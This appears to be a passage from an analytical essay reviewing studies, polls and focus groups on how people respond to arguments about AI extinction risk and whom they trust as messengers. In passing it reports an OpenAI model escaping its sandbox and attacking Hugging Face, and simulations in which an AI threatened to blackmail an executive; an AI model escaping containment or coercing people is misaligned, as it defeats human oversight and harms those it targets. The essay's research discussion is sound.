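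*Endorsements vs. information* reports less encouraging results for politicians as messengers. In a series of experiments during the pandemic, partisan endorsers often made people less willing to be vaccinated, and Trump's endorsement divided them. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often raised willingness and rarely divided people. When a politician takes an unexpected position, some listeners may react more to his party than to the surprise.

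An obvious interest can also lower trust in claims about which people had no prior opinion. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American doctors summaries of trials of invented drugs, which listed a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no one as the funder. The odds that doctors would prescribe a drug were about half as high with company funding as with NIH funding, even when the trial was rigorous. Company funding is some evidence of bias, but doctors who discount rigorous trials this heavily may reject good treatments.

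People without such training may discount too little. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), participants estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the participant guessed too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more. The participants then knew about the motive but not how far it had distorted the advice, and they did not lower their estimates enough to make up for it.

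Listeners also have to judge a speaker's interests. An employee who warns that his company's AI is dangerous may lose his job, but he may also gain an audience or a book contract. A campaigner might sincerely believe a claim he is also paid to promote. The experiments by Walster and by Eagly made the speaker's interest obvious. When that interest is unclear, a listener who already doubts the claim can find a selfish reason for almost any speaker to make it.

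## Experiments that expose people to arguments about AI risk

A few researchers have given people arguments about AI risk, which are closer to what the podcast listener hears than trivia, welfare proposals or vaccines are. They then asked people what they believed, what they supported or what they would do. How far the results apply to the listener depends partly on how new such arguments were to the participants.

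### Concern and awareness

Most Americans now have some opinion of AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters in which 56% were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI and 18% were more excited. Concern was least common among people under 35 (41%) and most common among those 65 or over (73%).

As many as 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone deals with it. But that statement combines two claims, and people tend to agree with statements in polls. A voter could agree without having heard why anyone expects AI to escape human control, let alone cause extinction.

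Figures on awareness are older and much lower. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to inform the public about threats to humanity's survival, measured awareness of the danger from AI at 7% in early 2023 and 12% by the middle of that year, according to a reply by one of its members on the Effective Altruism Forum. In an experiment the same year, the group counted people as more aware if they mentioned AI for the first time, or ranked it higher, among events that could cause human extinction. If the 7% and 12% come from a similar question, they leave out people who had heard the claim but did not think of it when asked.

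Awareness has probably grown since then, but people can worry about AI and still miss major news about it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held that July and August. Most participants had not heard that an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

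General unease about AI is a kind of prior attitude. A voter who feels it may accept the extinction claim more readily, even if the claim is new to her, because it fits her unease. The podcast listener is somewhat unusual in having no such leaning, since only about a quarter of voters in the June survey were neutral or unsure.

### The same people before and after

In the Existential Risk Observatory's 2023 experiment, Alexia Georgiadis divided 500 American and Dutch adults into ten groups of 50 and showed each group a news article or video about the danger from AI. Before and after, she asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next century. The average answer rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

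After the article or video, 40% of participants ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or mentioned it for the first time. Georgiadis counted each of these changes as a success but treated a fall the same as no change. Under that rule, a participant who moved AI up or down the list at random would count as more aware half the time. The average probability is a better measure because rises and falls can cancel out.

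The share of participants who became more aware ranged from 26% to 64% across groups. Forum readers of the results disagreed about why a CNN video had done especially well. One credited Stephen Hawking's appearance in it, and another credited the writer James Barrat's smooth delivery. The experiment can't show which explanation, if either, is right, because the speakers, arguments and format all differed between groups.

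The prior-exposure experiment closest to the podcast listener's situation took place at a book talk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at the talk, held at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human goals better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

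Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much people said they had heard or read about the arguments before:

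| Prior exposure | People | Estimate rose | Unchanged | Estimate fell | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 29 | 54 | 6 | +6 |

The bottom row includes the only person who had heard nothing, whose estimate rose. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, and each choosing the next range down would be enough to produce it. The difference between newcomers and people who had heard a great deal is better supported. Across the sample, the rank correlation between exposure and change was −0.38, where −1 would mean that people with more exposure always moved up less.

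Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of an upward shift. It compares the probability of the results if changes go upward 29 times in 35, as they did here, with their probability if upward and downward changes are equally likely:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ / (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

Among those who had heard a little, all nine who changed their estimates raised them, so the ratio is 2⁹ = 512. Such large ratios make it very unlikely that people were changing their answers at random. They don't show why the estimates rose, since people who wanted to please the speaker would also have raised theirs. The study had no control group that heard a talk on another subject, which could have shown how much of the rise was due to the arguments.

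The audience was also unusually worried about AI before the talk. 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Their median estimate of the danger was about 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. About 180 people attended, so half of them are missing from the results, and those who disliked the talk may have been less willing to fill in a second survey. Both researchers had also been on stage, and anonymous answers reduce the pressure to agree with them but may not remove it.

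Another problem is that Kestin and Soares asked about prior exposure only after the event. People who had just heard a surprising argument might therefore have rated their earlier knowledge lower than people who had not. That could produce part of the pattern in the table even if newcomers were no easier to persuade.

If the pattern is real, the simplest explanation is that familiar arguments had already had their effect. In that case, people who had heard a great deal should have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers, but Kestin and Soares found no significant relation between exposure and estimates before the talk. Newcomers who choose to attend such an event may already be worried, and people who follow the debate also hear counterarguments, which may have reversed some of the arguments' effect. Another possible explanation is idea inoculation, in which hearing weak versions earlier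 could have made experienced listeners more resistant, but the survey did not measure how good those versions were.

After the event, the estimates of people with less exposure to the subject had overtaken those of people with more (rank correlation −0.25). Some of this rise might disappear as the newcomers learned more, but nobody asked them again.

Average confidence also rose more among those who had heard a little, by 0.80 on a five-point scale compared with 0.30 for all participants. People who changed their estimates tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares see as a sign that their beliefs genuinely changed. But an hour with an articulate speaker could make people feel surer of a forecast without making them much better at judging it.

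### Experiments with a comparison group

Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a fearful article about AI, a hopeful one, a mixed one or no article. All three articles explained that powerful AI might lead to catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

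The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. When participants rated the existential risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of those who had read the fearful article chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group. Readers of the fearful article were also a third as likely as the control group to choose 1. Johanna found the same order when she asked how likely an existential catastrophe was within five years and within ten.

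Readers were randomly assigned to articles, so these differences are better evidence that arguments change beliefs than a rise in the same people's answers. Readers could still have guessed what the researcher hoped to hear, but they did not have to answer the same question before and after reading.

People also found the fearful article less credible, which reduced its effect on their beliefs. As in Bovens and Hartmann's model, people can come to believe a claim more while trusting its source less.

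Johanna attributes most of the fearful article's effect to the fear that readers reported. But readers reported this fear after reading, and those who already thought AI dangerous may have been more easily frightened. The articles differed in content as well as tone, since only some described ways to reduce the risk, and there was only one article of each kind.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, apparently because its readers thought regulation would be more effective, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.23, so it could have missed a smaller one. The fearful article raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. The fearful and hopeful articles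 both slightly increased people's intention to read more about the risks and talk about them.

Johanna asks readers to interpret her results with caution. The study was her first of this kind, and she says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, which makes it more likely that some significant results arose by chance. The effect on perceived risk is less likely than the others to be due to chance because it appeared on every question about existential risk.

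An experiment designed for another purpose offers a similar comparison. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks", affects how people perceive it. They found little or no immediate effect. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, they gave some participants a "Doomsday" packet containing excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and a report of simulations in which an AI model threatened to blackmail an executive.

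The final sample had 815 Americans without a background in computer science, 97 of whom read the Doomsday packet. The others read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. These are the average changes on five-point scales, combining the human-like and plain versions of each explanation:

| What participants read | AI is good for society | Testing can make AI safe | Humans may lose control of AI |
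|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday packet | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |
| Explanations of language models | +0.13 | +0.22 | −0.35 |
| Explanations of recommendation systems | +0.08 | +0.14 | −0.72 |

People who read the warnings ended up about 0.2 points more worried about losing control than those who read the explanations of language models. The last column shows a slight fall in their worry, but participants rated different statements before and after reading. The earlier statements included one that is easy to accept, that AI can influence people's opinions, while the later ones included the claim that humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced systems. Agreement fell in every group, and it fell least among those who had read the warnings.

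Hou and colleagues did not test that difference for significance, so it is only suggestive. It does show how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be without a second group, although the Harvard survey avoided this particular problem by repeating identical questions. The effect on opinions of AI's value to society is much clearer, but those opinions are evaluations of AI, and participants were not asked how likely extinction was.

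People who work on AI might respond differently. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings: the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the difficulty of controlling AI, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of rapid progress, or a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Participants rated nine statements before and after the reading, including one that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

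Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not significantly, and the readings had similar effects. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text if the groups were equal. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the effect size (d) is at least 0.84. The study could easily have missed an effect as large as the one a speaker's credibility has on people with no attitude and little knowledge (d = 0.75), so it doesn't establish that experts resist such arguments.

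Field also found that many experts did not know the basic ideas of AI safety research. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Experts who knew the term better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.23, or about 5% of the variation in their answers).

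Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism among experts. But worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Safety researchers, who made up about 9% of the sample, tend both to know the terms and to be worried. At Harvard, where everyone had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk, people who had heard more about the subject were not more worried before the talk.

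### Which messages make people want to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) measured people's willingness to act on warnings about AI rather than their belief in them. In October 2025, it tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

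Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method measures preferences between messages, so one theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. It also doesn't measure belief. People who think extinction from AI is quite likely may still prefer to sign a petition about chatbots for children, because the harm is closer and the remedy is easier to imagine.

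Picking a message in a survey is also easier than acting on it. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore lead to less action than its survey score suggests.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest psychological reasons for the poor result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate for AI. Johanna's results fit the first explanation poorly, since her fearful article made people more willing to read and talk about the risks. But she compared an article about catastrophe with no article, while Trippenbach and colleagues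 compared a short message about extinction with messages about other harms. A warning can therefore increase people's interest and still be less effective than a message about their children.

In the focus groups by Engagious, conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script about AI. The script began with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved to catastrophic dangers, including AI as a threat in its own right, and ended with proposals for regulation.

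In the first round, in late July, the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to support its warning about catastrophe. That was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack. Participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible, and many were horrified by the attack.

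An actual event may persuade people who would not take an executive's word, because they can judge for themselves what it implies. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script, openly admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction and replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Engagious does not say how many people took part. The advice to begin with present harms may be good, but Engagious did not test it in these focus groups, because it did not compare the script with one that started with catastrophe.

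Participants in the second round mentioned films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Engagious thinks these films gave them a familiar reference point, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues worry that films make the danger seem like fiction. Both could be right about different listeners. A vaguely remembered film may make the claim easier to imagine, but people who remember the film clearly may also remember that it was made up.

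Even in the first round, when the argument about catastrophe failed to persuade conservatives, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Support for regulation is therefore a poor measure of whether people accept the claim about extinction.

### Lasting effects and first exposure

The studies differ in what they compared and what they asked:

| Study | People | Comparison | What people reported |
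|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and videos, 2023 | 500 | Same people beforehand | Likelihood of extinction, ranking of dangers |
| Fearful and hopeful articles | 1,200 | Random control group | Size and likelihood of the risk, policy views, intentions |
| Readings for AI experts | 87 after the reading | Random group with an unrelated AI article | Agreement with nine statements |
| Eighteen short messages | 1,063 | Other messages | What would make them act |
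| Doomsday packet | 97 | Same people beforehand; other random groups | Views on society, testing and control |
| Harvard talk | 89 | Same people beforehand | Likelihood of the outcome, confidence, priority |
| Dial tests | Not stated | Earlier round with another script | Reactions while listening |

In every experiment, researchers took the last measurement during or soon after the session, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that applied to its own experiment, about 3.4 of the 6.8 points would remain. Effects that depend on weighing arguments generally last longer than those that depend on a speaker's standing, which is some reason to expect longer-lasting effects from an hour of discussion at Harvard than from a short video. Researchers could test whether the effects last by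 asking participants the same question a month later.

None of the studies isolates the effect of first exposure either. Kestin and Soares came closest by dividing their audience by how much people had heard before, but only 16 of the 89 had heard little or nothing, and all of them had chosen to come. Field measured familiarity among professionals, and the remaining studies reported results for newcomers and better-informed people together.

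A better experiment would ask people what they had heard before they received any argument. It would then randomly give both newcomers and people who knew the arguments either a case for taking extinction seriously or a text on another subject. The important quantity is the difference between two effects:

(newcomers with the argument − newcomers without) − (others with the argument − others without)

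This difference combines the sampling errors of four groups. For an 80% chance of detecting it, each group needs twice as many people as in a comparison of two groups, or about

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. Suppose the argument moves newcomers by 0.4 standard deviations and the others by 0.2. Detecting that difference of 0.2 would take 784 people in each group, or about 3,100 in all.

Newcomers also probably differ from other people in more than prior exposure. Someone who has still heard nothing about AI and extinction in 2026 may follow little news or have little interest in technology, and either trait, rather than the newness of the claim, could explain a stronger response. Researchers could reduce this problem by using an obscure argument about AI risk that almost nobody has heard and randomly assigning people to hear it once or twice.

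## Whom the public believes about AI risk

Most of the experiments on AI risk changed the speaker along with the argument, so their results don't show how much the speaker contributed. Other evidence comes from polls that ask people whom they trust on AI, and from a few experiments that attributed the same message to different sources. The polls are far more common, but people are poor judges of what sways them, as Cohen's students were.

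### Whom people say they trust

The most direct poll is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. The sources respondents trusted for guidance on AI safety included AI researchers at universities and non-profits, international bodies, and independent technology journalists, though one in five respondents trusted nobody.

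Distrust was more common among people who had never used AI (35% trusted nobody), Republican women (31%), conservatives (29%) and people in rural areas (29%). It was also more common among those who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects (30%), which is some evidence against the idea that people worry about AI because someone they trust told them to.

Ignorance doesn't fully explain distrust, either. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among the quarter with the highest scores, 26% trusted nobody. The 15% with the lowest scores trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university and non-profit researchers. That group has only about 300 people, so its percentages could be off by six points either way. Still, such people may believe a company's reassurances as readily as a professor's warnings.

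People told Bryson Gillette that they get their information about AI mainly from social media, traditional news and science communicators. So they usually hear a university researcher's warning from someone else, whom they may trust less.

Republicans and Democrats differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, but so far they are about equally likely to see AI as a serious risk. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports both findings from an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults. In the survey, 49% of Democrats, 47% of Republicans and 50% of independents considered AI very or extremely risky for society.

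Eom and colleagues also grouped people by what they call the cultural authority of science, which combines trust in scientific knowledge, willingness to defer to scientists in public decisions, and confidence that science and technology benefit society. Of those who scored low, 53% thought AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 48% of those who scored high. The gap in perceived benefits was much wider, at 18% of low scorers against 37% of high scorers. The measure itself accounts for part of this wider gap, since someone who thinks technology is generally beneficial will probably think the same of AI. The risk figures suggest that people can worry about AI without having much faith in scientists, and some may worry because scientists are building it.

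AI companies do badly in most polls, though they do not always do worst. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. Trippenbach and colleagues, who use the same survey, report that 42% said AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% said they do. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) scores institutions by the share of Americans who trust them to use AI responsibly minus the share who do not. AI companies scored −14, news organisations −22 and the federal government −28. The companies' score was +11 among people earning over $100,000 and −22 among those earning under $50,000.

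Trusting a company to use AI responsibly is different from believing what it says about AI. Someone who thinks a company is reckless may still believe it when it admits that its product is dangerous, much as the students in Walster's study believed a criminal who wanted stronger courts. People can also want an institution to make the rules without thinking well of it. The federal government had one of the lowest scores in Morning Consult's survey, but respondents to Bryson Gillette's survey put national regulators among their first choices to decide how companies develop advanced AI.

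These polls mostly ask about professions and institutions, which may leave out the people with the most influence. Morning Consult found that Americans trust only themselves and their own circle to use AI responsibly. Trippenbach and colleagues cite election research, going back to the 1940s, which found that voters were influenced mainly by talking to respected members of their own communities. If that holds for AI, what the podcast listener's friends think of the guest could matter more than the guest's job title. But choosing a party differs from judging a technical forecast, and none of these polls tested whether the finding applies to AI.

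### The same message from different speakers

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to one of five groups. Two groups read that AI saves energy and helps to monitor the environment, two read that it consumes as much electricity as some countries, and the fifth read nothing. In each pair, one text came from a scientist and the other from a news outlet, so comparing the two groups can show whether the messenger makes a difference.

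Participants then said how they thought AI would affect the environment, from −100 (negatively) to 100 (positively). The group that read nothing averaged 8.5. These are the differences from that group, adjusted for participants' background and existing attitudes:

| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

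Changing the message moved opinions by about 50 points, while changing the messenger moved them by at most two. The negative texts also made people about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, even though the texts were about something else. This again happened with both messengers.

The messenger made a significant difference to only one outcome. People who read the positive text leaned further towards buying an AI-enabled fridge if a scientist had written it (p = 0.036). That is probably chance. Brodeur and colleagues measured about 14 outcomes for both the positive and the negative texts, which makes 28 comparisons between messengers. If the messenger never mattered and the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one such result would be

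1 − 0.95²⁸ ≈ 0.76

With about 430 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.19 between the scientist and the news outlet on any one question. An effect as large as Kumkale and colleagues' 0.75 would have been obvious. But, as with the AI and human labels that Gallegos and colleagues tested, neither source gave people a reason to distrust it. The news outlet was also reporting what scientists had found, so people in both groups could attribute the message to science.

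Brodeur and colleagues also cite a home heating experiment by Hafner and colleagues (2019), which used four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness. The messenger made no difference to which heating people chose, but the way the message presented the options had a substantial effect.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial on catastrophic risk from AI. Electricity use may be a poor substitute, because anyone can understand a comparison with a country's consumption and the figure is in principle easy to check. People have much less basis for judging a claim about extinction, and the experiment with the fictitious answering machine suggests that they rely more on the source when the arguments are hard to judge. The messenger could therefore matter more for claims about extinction than for claims about electricity use.

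The closest evidence on catastrophe comes from focus groups by Engagious, in which the executives' warnings persuaded liberals better than conservatives, but this compares audiences, not speakers. Participants also disbelieved an optimistic script that promised dramatic gains in health, food production and the economy, so their doubts evidently extended beyond warnings.

### The communicators' demographics

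Some people who worry about AI think that its critics are the wrong messengers. One reader made this argument in a comment on *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The statement, published by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in 2023, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In a survey before the study, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The reader wrote that people probably ask themselves whether others like them are concerned about AI, and that most of those who warn about it are "nerdy white men" like himself. He recommended a wider range of messengers.

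Asking people for their reasons cannot settle this. When Rethink Priorities asked people why they disagreed with the statement, 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, 9% said AI would remain under human control, and 5% said it could not cause harm. The organisation acknowledges that such answers may be rationalisations. Someone put off by the people behind the statement might not realise it, or might prefer to give a more respectable reason.

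In Rethink Priorities' surveys, women were more likely than men to expect harm from AI and to support regulation or a pause. Other surveys show a similar pattern; Eom and colleagues, for example, found that 51% of women and 45% of men thought AI very or extremely risky for society. Rethink Priorities replied that its own results seemed to conflict with the reader's hypothesis that male messengers make women dismiss the danger. If the hypothesis were right, one would expect women to be less worried than men.

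This is a good reply to the strongest version of the claim, but a weaker version could still be true. Women might be more worried for other reasons and still respond less to male speakers. Suppose women would be 12 points more likely than men to worry about AI if the speakers were a mixed group, but the present speakers reduce the share of women who worry by 5 points. A survey would still find women 7 points more worried. Only an experiment could reveal the reduction. Rethink Priorities recognised this and said that one would be fairly easy to run.

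The reply also concerned sex, not race, and the evidence on race fits the reader's claim somewhat better. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 16% of adults wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or as fast as possible. Black adults made up 24% of this group, more than their share of the sample, while the people who wanted stricter conditions or a ban were disproportionately white. But the first group was also younger, two thirds male and much more likely to work in technology, and any of these differences might explain its enthusiasm. The figures don't show whom these people had heard speak.

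"People like me" can also mean people who share my values. In the HPV vaccine experiment, people were influenced by whether a professor appeared to share their ideas about society. If a campaign recruited women and members of ethnic minorities who all had the same politics and profession, a rural conservative might feel no closer to them than to the men they replaced.

### Warnings from inside the industry

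Some of the best-known warnings about AI come from the people who build it. Hundreds of researchers and executives, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed the CAIS statement. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were gambling with people's lives and that those who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. According to Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?*, a Polish news report, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei then published an essay arguing that companies were developing AI too fast to understand how it works and should slow down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him.

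Such warnings can be read as testimony against interest. Amodei's company earns money by developing AI, so it could lose customers and investment in a slowdown. An employee who resigns gives up a salary and sometimes valuable shares. People with that much to lose would be unlikely to give such warnings unless they believed them.

The other reading is that the warnings are marketing, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also saying that it is powerful. When Anthropic restricted access to its cybersecurity model Mythos in 2026, because it said criminals might misuse it, Altman called this "fear-based marketing". Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* notes that OpenAI soon released a security tool of its own and restricted access to that too. A call for everyone to slow down could also help a company that is ahead by making it harder for rivals to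 catch up.

Fast Company doubts that frightening the public is good for business. In an NBC poll in March 2026, 57% said that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and opinions of AI have worsened even as more people use it. This counts against reading the warnings as marketing only if they are aimed at consumers. The power that alarms the public might impress investors or government departments. The two readings are also compatible, since executives can believe a warning and welcome the publicity.

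Marketing is a less plausible motive for Coxon, because he had left Anthropic and accused it of irresponsibility. He denied that his post was a marketing ploy, but some commentators were unconvinced. His denial was weak evidence, since someone who was marketing would also deny it.

A listener does not have to be sure of a bad motive to discount a warning heavily. Suppose again that an unreliable speaker would give a warning 90% of the time if it suited his interests and 5% of the time if it went against them. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a listener who finds the two readings equally likely should use the average, 47.5%. If she starts by giving the claim a 5% chance and the speaker an even chance of being reliable, the results are:

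| How she reads the warning | Chance that an unreliable speaker would give it | Increase in the odds that the claim is true | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly marketing | 0.90 | 2.1 times | 10% |
| Equally likely to be either | 0.475 | 3.1 times | 14% |
| Certainly against interest | 0.05 | 21 times | 53% |

The undecided listener's belief ends up much closer to the cynic's than to the believer's. Even if she thought there was only a one in ten chance that the warning was marketing, an unreliable speaker would give it 13.5% of the time, and her belief would rise to about 31%. An insider who wants to be believed because he is speaking against his interests must therefore leave very little doubt about what those interests are. Resigning leaves less doubt than writing an essay while still in charge.

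No published survey seems to have asked people directly which reading they accept. The nearest evidence is a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 Americans that ended on 20 September 2026, shortly after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. The poll also found that 55% thought slowing down was a good thing and 13% thought it was a bad thing, while 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

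Both kinds of listener could have given these answers. Someone who thinks the executives are sincere might support a slowdown because the executives asked for one, while someone who thinks they are seeking publicity might support it because she doesn't trust them to behave responsibly without it.

It is also unclear whether the warnings changed anyone's mind. The share of people who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. If both polls were random samples of about the same size, sampling error alone could explain a change of this size. Interia links the mood after Coxon's post to a Politico poll in which 17% of Americans said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate risk. Without a similar poll from before the resignation, there is no way to tell how much the resignation affected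 these views.

Earlier warnings apparently drew less attention. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the CAIS statement and other prominent appeals, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until reports of suicides linked to chatbots appeared in August 2025. People can believe a warning without searching for more, so search volume measures curiosity better than acceptance. Still, these results suggest that famous researchers' signatures were not enough to make the public look into the subject.

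Politicians have since taken sides, but not strictly along party lines. Donald Trump has dismissed the fears as a hoax, while his former strategist Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders have both called for a slowdown. Republicans therefore have no signal of their party's position as clear as the one Cohen gave his students. Interia reports that Trump's voters were about as likely as Kamala Harris's to fear that AI would destroy humanity.

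An experiment could separate the two readings of insider warnings. Researchers would show people the same written warning, attributed to the head of an AI company, an employee who had resigned, a university researcher or nobody. They would then ask how likely people thought the danger was and, separately, why they thought the speaker had raised it. To detect a difference of d = 0.2 between any two attributions, they would need nearly 1,600 people in all.

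### When experts disagree in public

People say in polls that they trust AI researchers, but this does not necessarily favour those who warn about extinction, because researchers disagree about AI and are on average more optimistic than the public. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 people who had published papers on AI, most of whom worked at universities or research organisations. Only 9% thought that the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official survey. A summary of an interview by the podcaster Rob Wiblin reports a similar gap on jobs, with 56% of the public highly concerned about losses, compared with 25% of experts. A listener who adopted a typical researcher's views might well become less worried.

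O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. The team sees this as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives.

The figure counts only researchers who named this danger as their biggest worry, and others may believe in it too. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about fraud, because she expects fraud to affect people this year. A further 4% named "alignment and control", meaning whether AI systems will do what people want and remain under human control, and some of them may have had catastrophe in mind. The survey took place in mid-2024, and only about 4% of those invited are in the final results.

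The other large survey, run by AI Impacts in 2023, asked researchers for probabilities, and their median answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and concealed how uncertain they are. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, criticised the survey for leaving out ethics conferences. The public therefore hears experts disagree about both how dangerous AI is and how many experts believe it is dangerous.

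Research on other subjects suggests that visible disagreement strongly affects how people see expert opinion. In 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how a panel of economists had voted on various questions. Some also read a comment from one economist on each side. The comments made people less able to distinguish questions on which nearly all the economists agreed from those that divided them, even though they could see the votes. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen reported in 2014 that even a modest amount of scientific dissent reduced Americans' support for environmental policies.

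A podcast that invites one worried AI researcher and one unworried one could have the same effect as the comments in Koehler's study. The listener would probably conclude that the field is evenly split, regardless of the survey results. The correct impression is harder to define for AI researchers than for Koehler's economists, because there is no vote to show the listener and the two main surveys used different questions.

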